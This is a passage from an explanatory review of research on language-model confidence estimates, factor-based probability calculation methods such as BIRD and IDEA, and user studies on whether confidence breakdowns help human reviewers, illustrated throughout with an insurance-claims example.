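In a harder version without fixed options, another model proposes the candidate answers. The median AUROC was 0.59 for stated confidence and 0.67 for measures of the reasoning's shape. A third signal, coverage, depends on whether the proposed candidates include the right answer, and it reached 0.73. A logistic regression on all three signals reached 0.78.

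An insurer probably can't get the full gain of 19 points. To measure coverage as Boubnovski Martell and colleagues describe it, a judge model compares the candidates with the known correct answer, which nobody has for a new claim. Shape can be measured without the correct answer, but it doesn't always do better than stated confidence. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on medical questions, stated confidence reached 0.76 and shape only 0.66. Stated confidence added information to the other two signals in only six of the 18 settings.

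### Ambiguous answers in grading

Errors can also come from the item the model judges. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b mark students' short answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. They estimated how ambiguous each answer was from the grades people had given to similar answers.

A program sorts human-graded answers into clusters with similar meanings. If a share p of a cluster's answers is correct, its ambiguity is the entropy

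H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A cluster with nine correct answers out of ten has an ambiguity of 0.47, and one with five out of ten has the maximum of 1. A new answer gets the ambiguity of the nearest cluster. A random forest then combines this value with stated confidence, token probability, agreement among repeated gradings and answer length.

Stated confidence alone had a Brier score of 0.194, even after recalibration. The combination without ambiguity scored 0.172, and adding ambiguity lowered the score to 0.138. If teachers regraded the 40% of answers with the lowest combined confidence, the model's accuracy on the rest would be about 90%, compared with 70% over all answers.

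The clusters may measure something besides ambiguity. Cong and colleagues group the answers without looking at the questions, so "it evaporates" could be right for one question and wrong for another without being ambiguous in either. The study also covers only one model and one dataset. An insurer could try the same method by grouping similar past claims and measuring how often their outcomes differed.

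### Predicting errors without explaining the number

A signal that predicts errors better than stated confidence does must contain information that the stated confidence lacks. The signal is therefore useful for catching errors, but this isn't evidence that it helped produce the stated confidence.

A factor can explain a model's stated confidence without helping to predict its errors, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model always wrote ten times its ability rating as its confidence, so that an 8 became 80%. Ability would explain the confidence, but using both wouldn't predict errors any better than using the confidence alone. Now suppose the model gives 80% on 200 claims. It reports an effort of 3 on half of them and gets 90 of those 100 right. It reports an effort of 8 on the other half and gets 70 right. Effort helps predict errors here, but it can't explain the confidence, which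 was 80% on every claim.

The clearest real example is the grading study, where the program calculated ambiguity from human grades the model never saw, so that value can't have influenced the model's stated confidence. Hedging could have influenced it, since the model writes its reasoning before the number. To test this, Pandey and colleagues would have had to delete the hedges and ask for the confidence again, which they didn't do.

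Bhattacharyya and colleagues have some indirect evidence about effort. They asked four models for each rating separately and compared the results with the ratings the models gave together. Confidence hardly changed, with agreement scores of 0.90 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. So writing down an effort rating first had little influence on the confidence rating that followed. Both ratings could still reflect a common cause, such as the difficulty of the question.

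If the cyclist's file shows 80% confidence and an effort rating of 8, the insurer's reviewer should treat the verdict as 70% likely to be right. She shouldn't tell the cyclist that effort was one of the model's reasons for the 80%.

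## Can the probability be calculated from factors instead?

An insurer can ask the model only to name and judge the factors, then calculate the probability from those judgments with a fixed formula, instead of starting from a stated 80% and looking for an explanation. The factors account for the calculated number exactly, because the formula uses nothing else.

### A three-factor calculation

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, developed an early method of this kind. It gives each finding its own probability, which is the chance that the claim is valid if nobody knew anything else about it. For three findings with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the formula is

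P = p₁p₂p₃ / (p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃))

Suppose the findings in the cyclist's file are a genuine invoice (80%), photographs that fit her account (70%) and a late report (30%). Then

p₁p₂p₃ = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.042

P = 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.042) = 0.80

In log-odds, the findings simply add up: 1.39 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 1.39.

Suppose the reviewer reads in the policy that reports are allowed two weeks, so the cyclist's report, made after nine days, wasn't late. She changes the finding to "on time", which has a probability of 60%. The two products become 0.336 and 0.024, and the result rises from 80% to 93%. This edit adds 1.25 to the log-odds of any file, so a claim at 50% would go to 78%. The reviewer can calculate this without asking the model again, whereas she couldn't predict the new number if she wrote the correction into a prompt.

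### How BIRD finds the probabilities

The model proposes factors from a general description, such as "a cyclist claims for repairs", before it sees the file, so that the details of one case don't influence which factors it chooses. It writes ten sentences about situations that favor each outcome, summarizes them as factors with possible values, and judges which outcome each value supports. A program drops any factor that makes no difference, such as the color of the bicycle.

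The model then uses a seven-step scale, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", to rate 128 imaginary cases in which every factor has a value. Feng and colleagues convert these ratings to fixed numbers, such as 20% for "unlikely" and 80% for "likely". They adjust the probabilities of the individual findings until the formula reproduces these numbers as closely as possible.

For a real case, the model decides which findings the text implies. If the text doesn't indicate a factor's value, BIRD treats each possible value as equally likely. If the file didn't say when the cyclist reported the accident, the result would be the average of 80% and 93%, or about 87%.

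### IDEA step by step

IDEA, which He and colleagues published in April 2026, learns the numbers behind the words and allows factors to depend on each other. It has five steps:

1. The model describes 20 situations that would lead to an outcome and summarizes them as yes-or-no factors. It checks that each factor helps distinguish the outcomes and that the factors together cover the details of the case, and revises the list until both hold.
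2. It rates imaginary cases on the same seven-step scale. Six factors have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the model rates them all. If there are more than 256 combinations, it rates a random 256.
3. A program fits a logistic regression to the ratings. The regression needs a number for "likely", but the best number depends on the regression, so the program estimates them in turn. Suppose "likely" currently means 85% and the regression predicts 75% for a case with that rating. The program uses a value in between, about 80%, refits the regression, updates the number for "likely", and repeats until the results settle.
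4. For a real case, the model marks each factor as positive, negative or undetermined.
5. The model fills in all the undetermined factors together, 50 times, and the program averages the 50 resulting probabilities. If the cyclist reported on time in 40 of the 50 versions and late in 10, the figures from the earlier example give 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 80%, or about 91%.

Filling in the factors together preserves links between them, such as between a high income and a stable job. The regression also has a term for every pair of factors, so a report made promptly can count for more when the invoice is poor.

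The method is slow. With six factors, it takes about 84 model calls to set up and 56 for each case. On Qwen3-8B, one case took 18.4 seconds when the calls ran one after another, compared with 0.8 seconds for a directly stated probability.

### Accuracy against direct prompting

He and colleagues tested IDEA on five datasets about share prices, loans, common sense, planning and the order of events. With Qwen3-32B, IDEA chose the right outcome in 78.6% of cases on average. Without IDEA, the same model got 73.2% when it stated a probability directly and 67.7% when it reasoned first. BIRD got 71.4%.

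Smaller models gained much less over direct prompting, with 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.2 for Qwen3-4B. When the researchers removed any one of the pair terms, the learned numbers for words, or the step that fills in unknowns jointly, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to between 71.0% and 71.8%, below direct prompting.

On the loan dataset, which is closest to the insurer's task, IDEA classified 68.9% of applicants correctly, compared with 63.0% for direct prompting. Both were less accurate than approving everyone, which would have been right 70% of the time because 700 of the 1,000 applicants in the dataset were good risks.

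### A test of ranking, not calibration

He and colleagues tested how well IDEA's probabilities rank cases, although they describe the probabilities as calibrated. They used 500 pairs of conditions that support the same outcome. People had judged which condition in each pair supports the outcome more strongly, or whether the two are equal, and a method's probabilities had to match those judgments. Probabilities can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, and He and colleagues don't report an expected calibration error or a Brier score.

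Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar ranking test in *ANCHOR* with their own successor to BIRD. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of each label's cases that a method finds with the share of its labels that are right. Guessing scores about 0.33, and a perfect method scores 1.

| Model | Direct number | BIRD | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.30 | 0.59 | not tested |
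| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.61 (ANCHOR) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.69 (IDEA) |

The rows come, in order, from Feng and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and He and colleagues. The three studies used different test pairs and averages, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

BIRD's result depends heavily on how the evaluation handles cases that its factors don't cover. Feng and colleagues left these cases out, but Qiu and colleagues kept them in and found that BIRD's factors matched only 87.8% of the conditions, which put BIRD below direct prompting. When they forced every condition to match at least one factor, BIRD's score rose to 0.53. They warn that reducing "unknown" results this way can produce confident but wrong matches.

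The exact probabilities made little difference. When Feng and colleagues skipped the fitting with Llama 3.1 and gave every finding 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on which outcome it supported, the score fell only from 0.59 to 0.57. Most of BIRD's advantage therefore seems to come from listing the relevant findings and combining them consistently.

### Errors in the ratings and judgments

IDEA relies on the model to rate cases in a sensible order. To check this, He and colleagues compared pairs of imaginary cases in which one case had all the positive factors of the other and at least one more. The model rated the better case at least as likely to succeed in 87.6% of 7,680 pairs, and lower in the rest.

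Ties counted as consistent, so a model that answered "likely" every time would have scored 100%. The test also checks only the order of the ratings, so it can't show whether "likely" should mean 70% or 85%.

The researchers also checked the model's judgments of the factors. Three people labeled the factors in 150 cases as positive, negative or undetermined. Qwen3-32B gave the right label 86.3% of the time, and it correctly judged whether the text settled a factor 91.5% of the time. The cases came from the three reasoning datasets, so these results don't show how well the model would read a loan application or an insurance file.

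With an accuracy of 86.3% per factor, the model would judge all six factors correctly in only 0.863⁶ = 41% of cases if its errors were independent. Most single mistakes won't change the verdict, but some have a large effect. Suppose that in the three-factor example, a forged invoice gives the claim a probability of 5%. The other two findings cancel out, so a model that mistakes the forgery for a genuine invoice raises the claim's probability from 5% to 80%.

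The main cause of errors changed with the size of the model. Among the wrong decisions that He and colleagues examined, misjudged factors caused 58% for Qwen3-4B but 32% for Qwen3-32B, for which the most common cause was the regression, at 43%. In one misjudgment, Qwen3-4B marked an executive's evaluation as thorough although he had "dismissed the proposal without reviewing the supporting data".

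### Whether the factors suffice

BIRD and IDEA both assume that the listed factors contain everything relevant to the outcome. He et al. tested this for loans by asking three credit analysts for their own factors. The analysts named nine and the model seven, with six in common. The three that the model missed included the applicant's existing relationship with the bank and the quality of any guarantor. Adding the missing factors raised accuracy by 2.3 points, while removing the most important factor, stable employment, lowered it by 8.4.

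An omission of this kind doesn't show up in the arithmetic. In one share-price case, all four factors were positive and IDEA gave an 81% chance of a rise, but the price fell. He et al. blame a warning signal from the options market that none of the factors covered. The fall alone doesn't prove that 81% was too high, and a rise wouldn't have revealed the missing signal.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, provide a more direct test of how much a short list leaves out. In the simplest version of their method, the model writes one argument for a claim and one against it and scores each from 0 to 1. A formula starts at 0.5 and moves toward the stronger side. With scores of 0.85 for and 0.70 against, the result is

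0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575

On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly, but the formula was right only 74% of the time. Either the two arguments left out something the model used in its direct answers, or the model scored them badly. Replacing the neutral 0.5 with the model's own estimate of the probability that the claim was true raised the formula's accuracy to 83%, but the calculation then starts from the kind of unexplained number it was meant to replace.

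### Factors that overlap

Adding factors makes omissions less likely, but it also makes it easier to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the file contains an invoice and an email from the repair shop, each supporting a probability of 80% on its own. BIRD's formula combines them into 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. If the email only repeats the invoice, the probability should stay at 80%.

Qiu and colleagues deal with this by grouping related factors under a hidden variable, such as "the shop's paperwork is honest". If the model estimates that honest paperwork is three times as common among valid claims as among invalid ones, matching documents from the shop can raise a 50% probability to at most 75%, however many there are. ANCHOR averages the result with one from a simple formula like BIRD's. In one run with Qwen2.5-72B, the full method scored 0.60, but only 0.40 when they expanded the list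 of factors without grouping them.

### When the rule is already known

Sometimes the rule for combining the factors is already known. If the policy pays only when the invoice is genuine and the report came in time, its wording gives both the factors and the rule. It is then much safer to assume that the factors are sufficient than when the model invents them.

In *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) tested this situation with multiple-choice questions. For a question about where travelers see tiny bottles of shampoo, one option is "hotels AND gym showers". Other options use "or" or "neither/nor". The model scores hotels and gym showers separately, without seeing the combined options. A program then finds the yes-or-no answers for the individual places that best fit those scores while making exactly one option true.

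With Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score rose from 48.3 out of 100 for the best direct prompt to 77.0. On "neither/nor" questions, it rose from 13.9 to 76.8, so the model often got the parts right but failed to combine them.

The remaining errors come from wrong judgments about the parts, because the researchers built the questions so that the program always picks the right option when every judgment is right. With the model's real judgments, before calibration, 83.0% of the parts and 75.8% of the final answers were right. One wrong part often makes the result of an "and" or "neither/nor" wrong, but the result of an "or" can still be right. The method also picks an option without giving a probability, so a reviewer wouldn't learn how close the decision was.

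### Confidence in individual facts

A model can also reach a right answer from a wrong fact. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked whether a film by Akira Kurosawa or one by Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. The model correctly answers Kurosawa but dates his first award to 1980 instead of 1951.

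The researchers had models list the facts behind each answer and gave each fact its own confidence, mainly by asking the question ten times and counting how many replies contained the fact. They used the lowest confidence as the score for the whole set. Facts at 90% and 30% therefore score 30%, the upper limit on the chance that both are right.

Across three models, this score detected right answers based on wrong facts with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.84, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence in the answer. It missed errors when the model's confidence in a wrong fact was 100%. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 such facts, and about half had a number or date that was slightly off, such as 1873 for 1871. An insurer should therefore check dates and amounts against the documents even when the model repeats them consistently.

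Asking for the facts sometimes made confidence in the answer better calibrated as well. Llama 4 Maverick's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.42 when the model gave only an answer and 0.24 when it also listed and rated its facts. For Phi-4, whose confidence came from repeated sampling, the error rose slightly, from 0.14 to 0.16.

### Editing a factor

A reviewer can edit a calculated probability by correcting a finding or changing a weight. Correcting a finding, as in the change from "late" to "on time", affects one claim, while changing a weight affects every claim the insurer processes afterward. In an illustration from He and colleagues, setting the weight of credit history to zero raises an applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%.

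Telling a model to ignore a factor only partly removes its effect. With Qwen3-32B, the instruction reduced the effect by only 6% to 41%. Setting the factor's weight and pair terms to zero completely removes its direct effect on the formula's result, but related information remains. If an insurer deletes the cyclist's job from the list but keeps her income, the job can still affect the result indirectly.

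Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of a supporting argument can never lower their formula's result. In one of their examples, a user spots faulty reasoning in the argument against a claim and lowers that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the answer from a wrong "false" to a correct "true".

He and colleagues also gave experts 100 cases that IDEA had decided wrongly. The experts corrected 38 of them by removing or adding factors. Equivalent feedback in words, given to a model that reasons before answering, corrected 12. With two possible outcomes, any edit that moves the probability across 50% corrects a wrong decision. The same edit might spoil decisions that were right, but the experts worked only on wrong ones, and He and colleagues don't report how often that would have happened.

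### The calculated number and the model's own

The factors explain the calculated probability, which may differ from what the model would state if asked directly. With Qwen3-32B, the accuracy of IDEA and direct prompting differed by 5.4 percentage points, so their verdicts must have differed in at least 5.4% of cases on average. IDEA's weights summarize how the model rated imaginary cases, but the model's direct judgment of a real case may depend on details missing from all of them.

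Suppose the formula gives 80% for the cyclist's claim and the model, asked directly, gives 60%. The invoice, the photographs and the reporting date fully account for the 80% but don't explain the 60%. The reviewer can't assume the calculated figure is better, since Potash found that totals computed from a model's component probabilities were closer to the truth less than half the time. To choose between them, the insurer would have to check both methods against the outcomes of past claims.

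## Do breakdowns help a person review a decision?

A breakdown helps a reviewer if it leads her to accept more of the model's right verdicts or reject more of its wrong ones. Feeling better informed or trusting the model more doesn't count, since a more trusting reviewer may approve more bad claims. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise treat overreliance as a behavior, such as accepting a wrong output, rather than a feeling about the system.

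### Counting accepted and rejected verdicts

Suppose the insurer's model judges 100 claims and gets 80 right. One reviewer sees each verdict with a bare percentage. Another, equally able, also sees a list of factors:

| Reviewer sees | Right verdicts accepted | Right verdicts rejected | Wrong verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
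| Percentage and factors | 72 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 78 |

The second reviewer makes eight more correct decisions, but only because she accepts more verdicts, both right and wrong. She catches six of the model's 20 errors, while the first reviewer catches ten. She is also slightly worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. She accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. The first reviewer accepts 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 points. If the second reviewer had accepted every verdict without reading anything, she would have made 80 correct decisions.

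Showing the factors led to 12 fewer wrong rejections but four more wrong acceptances. The insurer therefore loses money overall if a wrong acceptance costs more than three times as much as a wrong rejection.

In many experiments, people decide once before they see the model's advice and again afterward. This separates people who followed the advice from people who already agreed with it. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to follow correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right keep it despite wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Twenty used this two-step procedure, and 20 tested lay people or crowdworkers rather than professionals.

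### Warren's experiment with 208 crowdworkers

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of uncertainty improve decisions. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, Qwen2.5-14B gave a verdict of true or false, and the screen showed a certainty percentage.

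One group also read an explanation of the certainty, written with CLUE, which described where the evidence agreed or conflicted. A second group read an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

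| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | Percentage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Correct decisions | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |

The last row counts a decision as correct if the participant used a right verdict or asked for more research on a wrong one. The groups did almost equally well, and the differences in how often they used the model's verdicts weren't statistically significant. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

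Participants rated both kinds of explanation about 3.8 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.3 for the repeated percentage, so an insurer that relied on a satisfaction survey would conclude that the explanations worked. The explanations didn't make participants more confident in their own decisions, though. Sun reports average confidence between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 in all three groups.

Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, so the percentage did affect their decisions. But Warren and colleagues had deliberately included equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at each certainty level, so the percentage didn't indicate which verdicts were right. The experiment therefore can't show what an explanation adds when the percentage is informative.

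The researchers calculated the number from the entropy of the model's output, so it also wasn't a stated confidence. For the windmill claim, the screen showed the verdict "false" with a certainty of 31%. With only two possible verdicts, the model's choice should normally have a probability of at least 50%, so a participant who read 31% as the chance of being right would have misunderstood it. The researchers also edited some explanations to make their lengths more similar and to add missing references to the percentage, so participants read tidier explanations than CLUE produced.

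### The role of the evidence

Participants said they had used the evidence documents in 68% of their decisions, more than the explanation (52%), the verdict (41%) or the certainty (31%). In the group without a real explanation, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. So the explanations replaced some of the reading, without making decisions much better or worse.

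Warren and colleagues argue that access to the evidence helped people judge the model's output critically. That seems likely, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't measure how much having them helped.

A small pilot may be more relevant to the insurer than the main experiment. The researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false. People often focused on the documents and ignored the model's explanations, because they could answer without them. The researchers then asked instead whether to use the model's verdict, and added the time limit. An insurance reviewer is closer to the people in the pilot, because she has the file and must decide whether the insurance claim is valid.

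### A score for each argument

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a breakdown of stated confidence. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a single uncertainty score that the model had stated for each answer. A third also saw a diagram of the arguments for and against each answer, with a score for each argument, using the method of Freedman and colleagues. The last group saw the answers with the less certain words shaded red, based on token probabilities. Everyone could follow links in the answers or search the web.

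| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Score per argument | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. People who saw a score for each argument checked less. They searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%, and clicked links on 32% instead of 56%. They were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking.

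This result is worrying for an insurer, because the main reason to show the factors is to get the reviewer to phone the repair shop. But the questions were hard enough that checking often didn't help. One participant who described checking carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right. The displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and drew the scores, so the amount of detail may not be the only cause.

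### Component verdicts that agree

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, split the model's advice into verdicts without numbers. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 judged each car three times in separate calls, from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time, and others also saw the two component verdicts. Half of each group got written explanations as well. The table gives percentages of all decisions:

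| Display | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| With component verdicts | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| With an explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With both | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

The share of correct decisions rises from the first row to the last, and explanations had a small but statistically significant effect on it. But as with the two insurance reviewers, this is mostly because people accepted more advice, both right and wrong. People who saw everything accepted 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice, compared with 68% and 56% for people who saw only the overall verdict. Both groups accepted right advice about 12 points more often than wrong advice. All four groups did worse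 than the 75% they would have achieved by always agreeing with the model.

The component verdicts raised acceptance only when they agreed. Seeing a conflict between the photographs and the specifications made no difference to people's decisions. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often in both situations, so agreement was no evidence of accuracy in this experiment, and people lost nothing by ignoring a conflict. Accepting more often when the components agree could be useful in a system where agreement does go with accuracy. Participants had no way to know which kind of system they were using, and neither does a reviewer who sees "invoice: valid, photographs: valid".

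### Persuasive and long explanations

Reasons written in prose can have the same effect without separate verdicts on each component. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

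Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, and in an exploratory analysis their acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. The extremely persuasive explanation slowed people down, and they followed the prediction less often than with the neutral one, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. So an insurer can't prevent overreliance just by telling its model to write neutrally.

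*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' token probabilities with readers' estimates of whether the answers were right. The readers saw each answer and an explanation but no confidence score. The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information in the token probabilities did not reach the readers.

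In a second experiment, the explanations came in three lengths and began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers gave higher estimates when the opening words were more confident, and also when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the opening words.

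Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the opening words happened to match the token probability. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when the same readers answered multiple-choice questions themselves, their accuracy didn't improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's own answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. An insurance reviewer who learns that a verdict is doubtful also needs a way to resolve the doubt.

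### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Explanations have also produced one large success. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. To correct a wrong answer, participants had to reject it and find the right one.

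| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were also the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large and statistically significant. A list of probabilities, the most numerical form of help, did not improve accuracy.

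The result didn't hold for visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants who read a language model's explanations corrected 16% of wrong answers, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the two groups saw answers from different models. In another puzzle study, 27 people answered three times. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the model's answer and was 49% after they saw an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

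Cohen and colleagues conclude that the kind of help should fit the task. One likely reason for the difference is that a logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a reader who doubts a step can look back at the text and see whether it follows. A verbal description of shapes and shading is harder to check against the picture.

### Professional fraud analysts

Crowdworkers judging car prices may not behave like people who review claims every day. Two experiments tested professional fraud analysts, whose work resembles claims review. A model scored online purchases for fraud risk, and the analysts reviewed those with intermediate scores. In some conditions they also saw which features had contributed to the score, according to one of three explanation methods, including SHAP, which uses Shapley values.

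In the first experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021), the analysts made more accurate decisions with explanations. But half of the purchases in the test were fraudulent, far more than in the analysts' normal work, and the researchers gave every mistake equal weight.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They restored the true fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They also measured the money at stake:

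percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue if every decision were right

By this measure, approving a fraudulent order for $2,000 counts a hundred times as much as approving one for $20. With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three methods improved on the score alone.

The first experiment had only three analysts, so one person's habits could affect the results of both. The score came from a random forest, not a language model, and the explanations were feature contributions rather than prose. Even so, this work comes closest to testing the insurer's situation, and the benefit disappeared once the task resembled the real job.

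Companies and public bodies often answer doubts about a model by promising that a person will review its output. In its discussion of confidence scores, *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, cites Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight often make assumptions about reviewers' abilities that still need evidence.

### Points to verify or false reassurance

People who favor breakdowns argue that they help a reviewer decide what to check. For example, she can check the remark about the undamaged fork against the photographs. Opponents argue that a list of factors makes a poorly supported confidence figure look well founded, whether or not anyone checks the factors.

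On the evidence so far, the second view usually holds. Component verdicts and neutral explanations both made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong, and scores for each argument made them check less. The first view can hold under good conditions, as it did with the logic questions. In Warren's experiment, the explanations neither helped nor harmed decisions when the documents were one click away.

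Having the evidence close by is probably the most important of those conditions. Nearly two-thirds of Warren's participants opened every document, whereas only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside websites in the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite. So the insurer should put the photograph of the fork next to the sentence about it. It should also name the source. Warren and colleagues removed the source names, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

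The reviewer must also be able to check the factor. "Invoice: 90%" gives her nothing to check, but she can confirm or refute the remark about the fork in a minute without knowing how the model works. A factor she can correct, as in IDEA, may be even more useful.

Mishra and colleagues propose showing the verdict for each factor only when the verdicts conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the model's reliability. They haven't tested this. It would remove the reassurance of seeing matching verdicts, but a reviewer might soon learn that an empty space means the factors agree.

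The insurer could also ask the reviewer for her own decision before she sees the model's. Raees and Papangelis list this kind of procedure, known as cognitive forcing, among the few that improved reliance in the experiments they reviewed. In those experiments, merely displaying the model's uncertainty had no effect. Asking for her decision first takes time on every claim, including the many on which she and the model would have agreed, so an insurer might reserve it for large claims.
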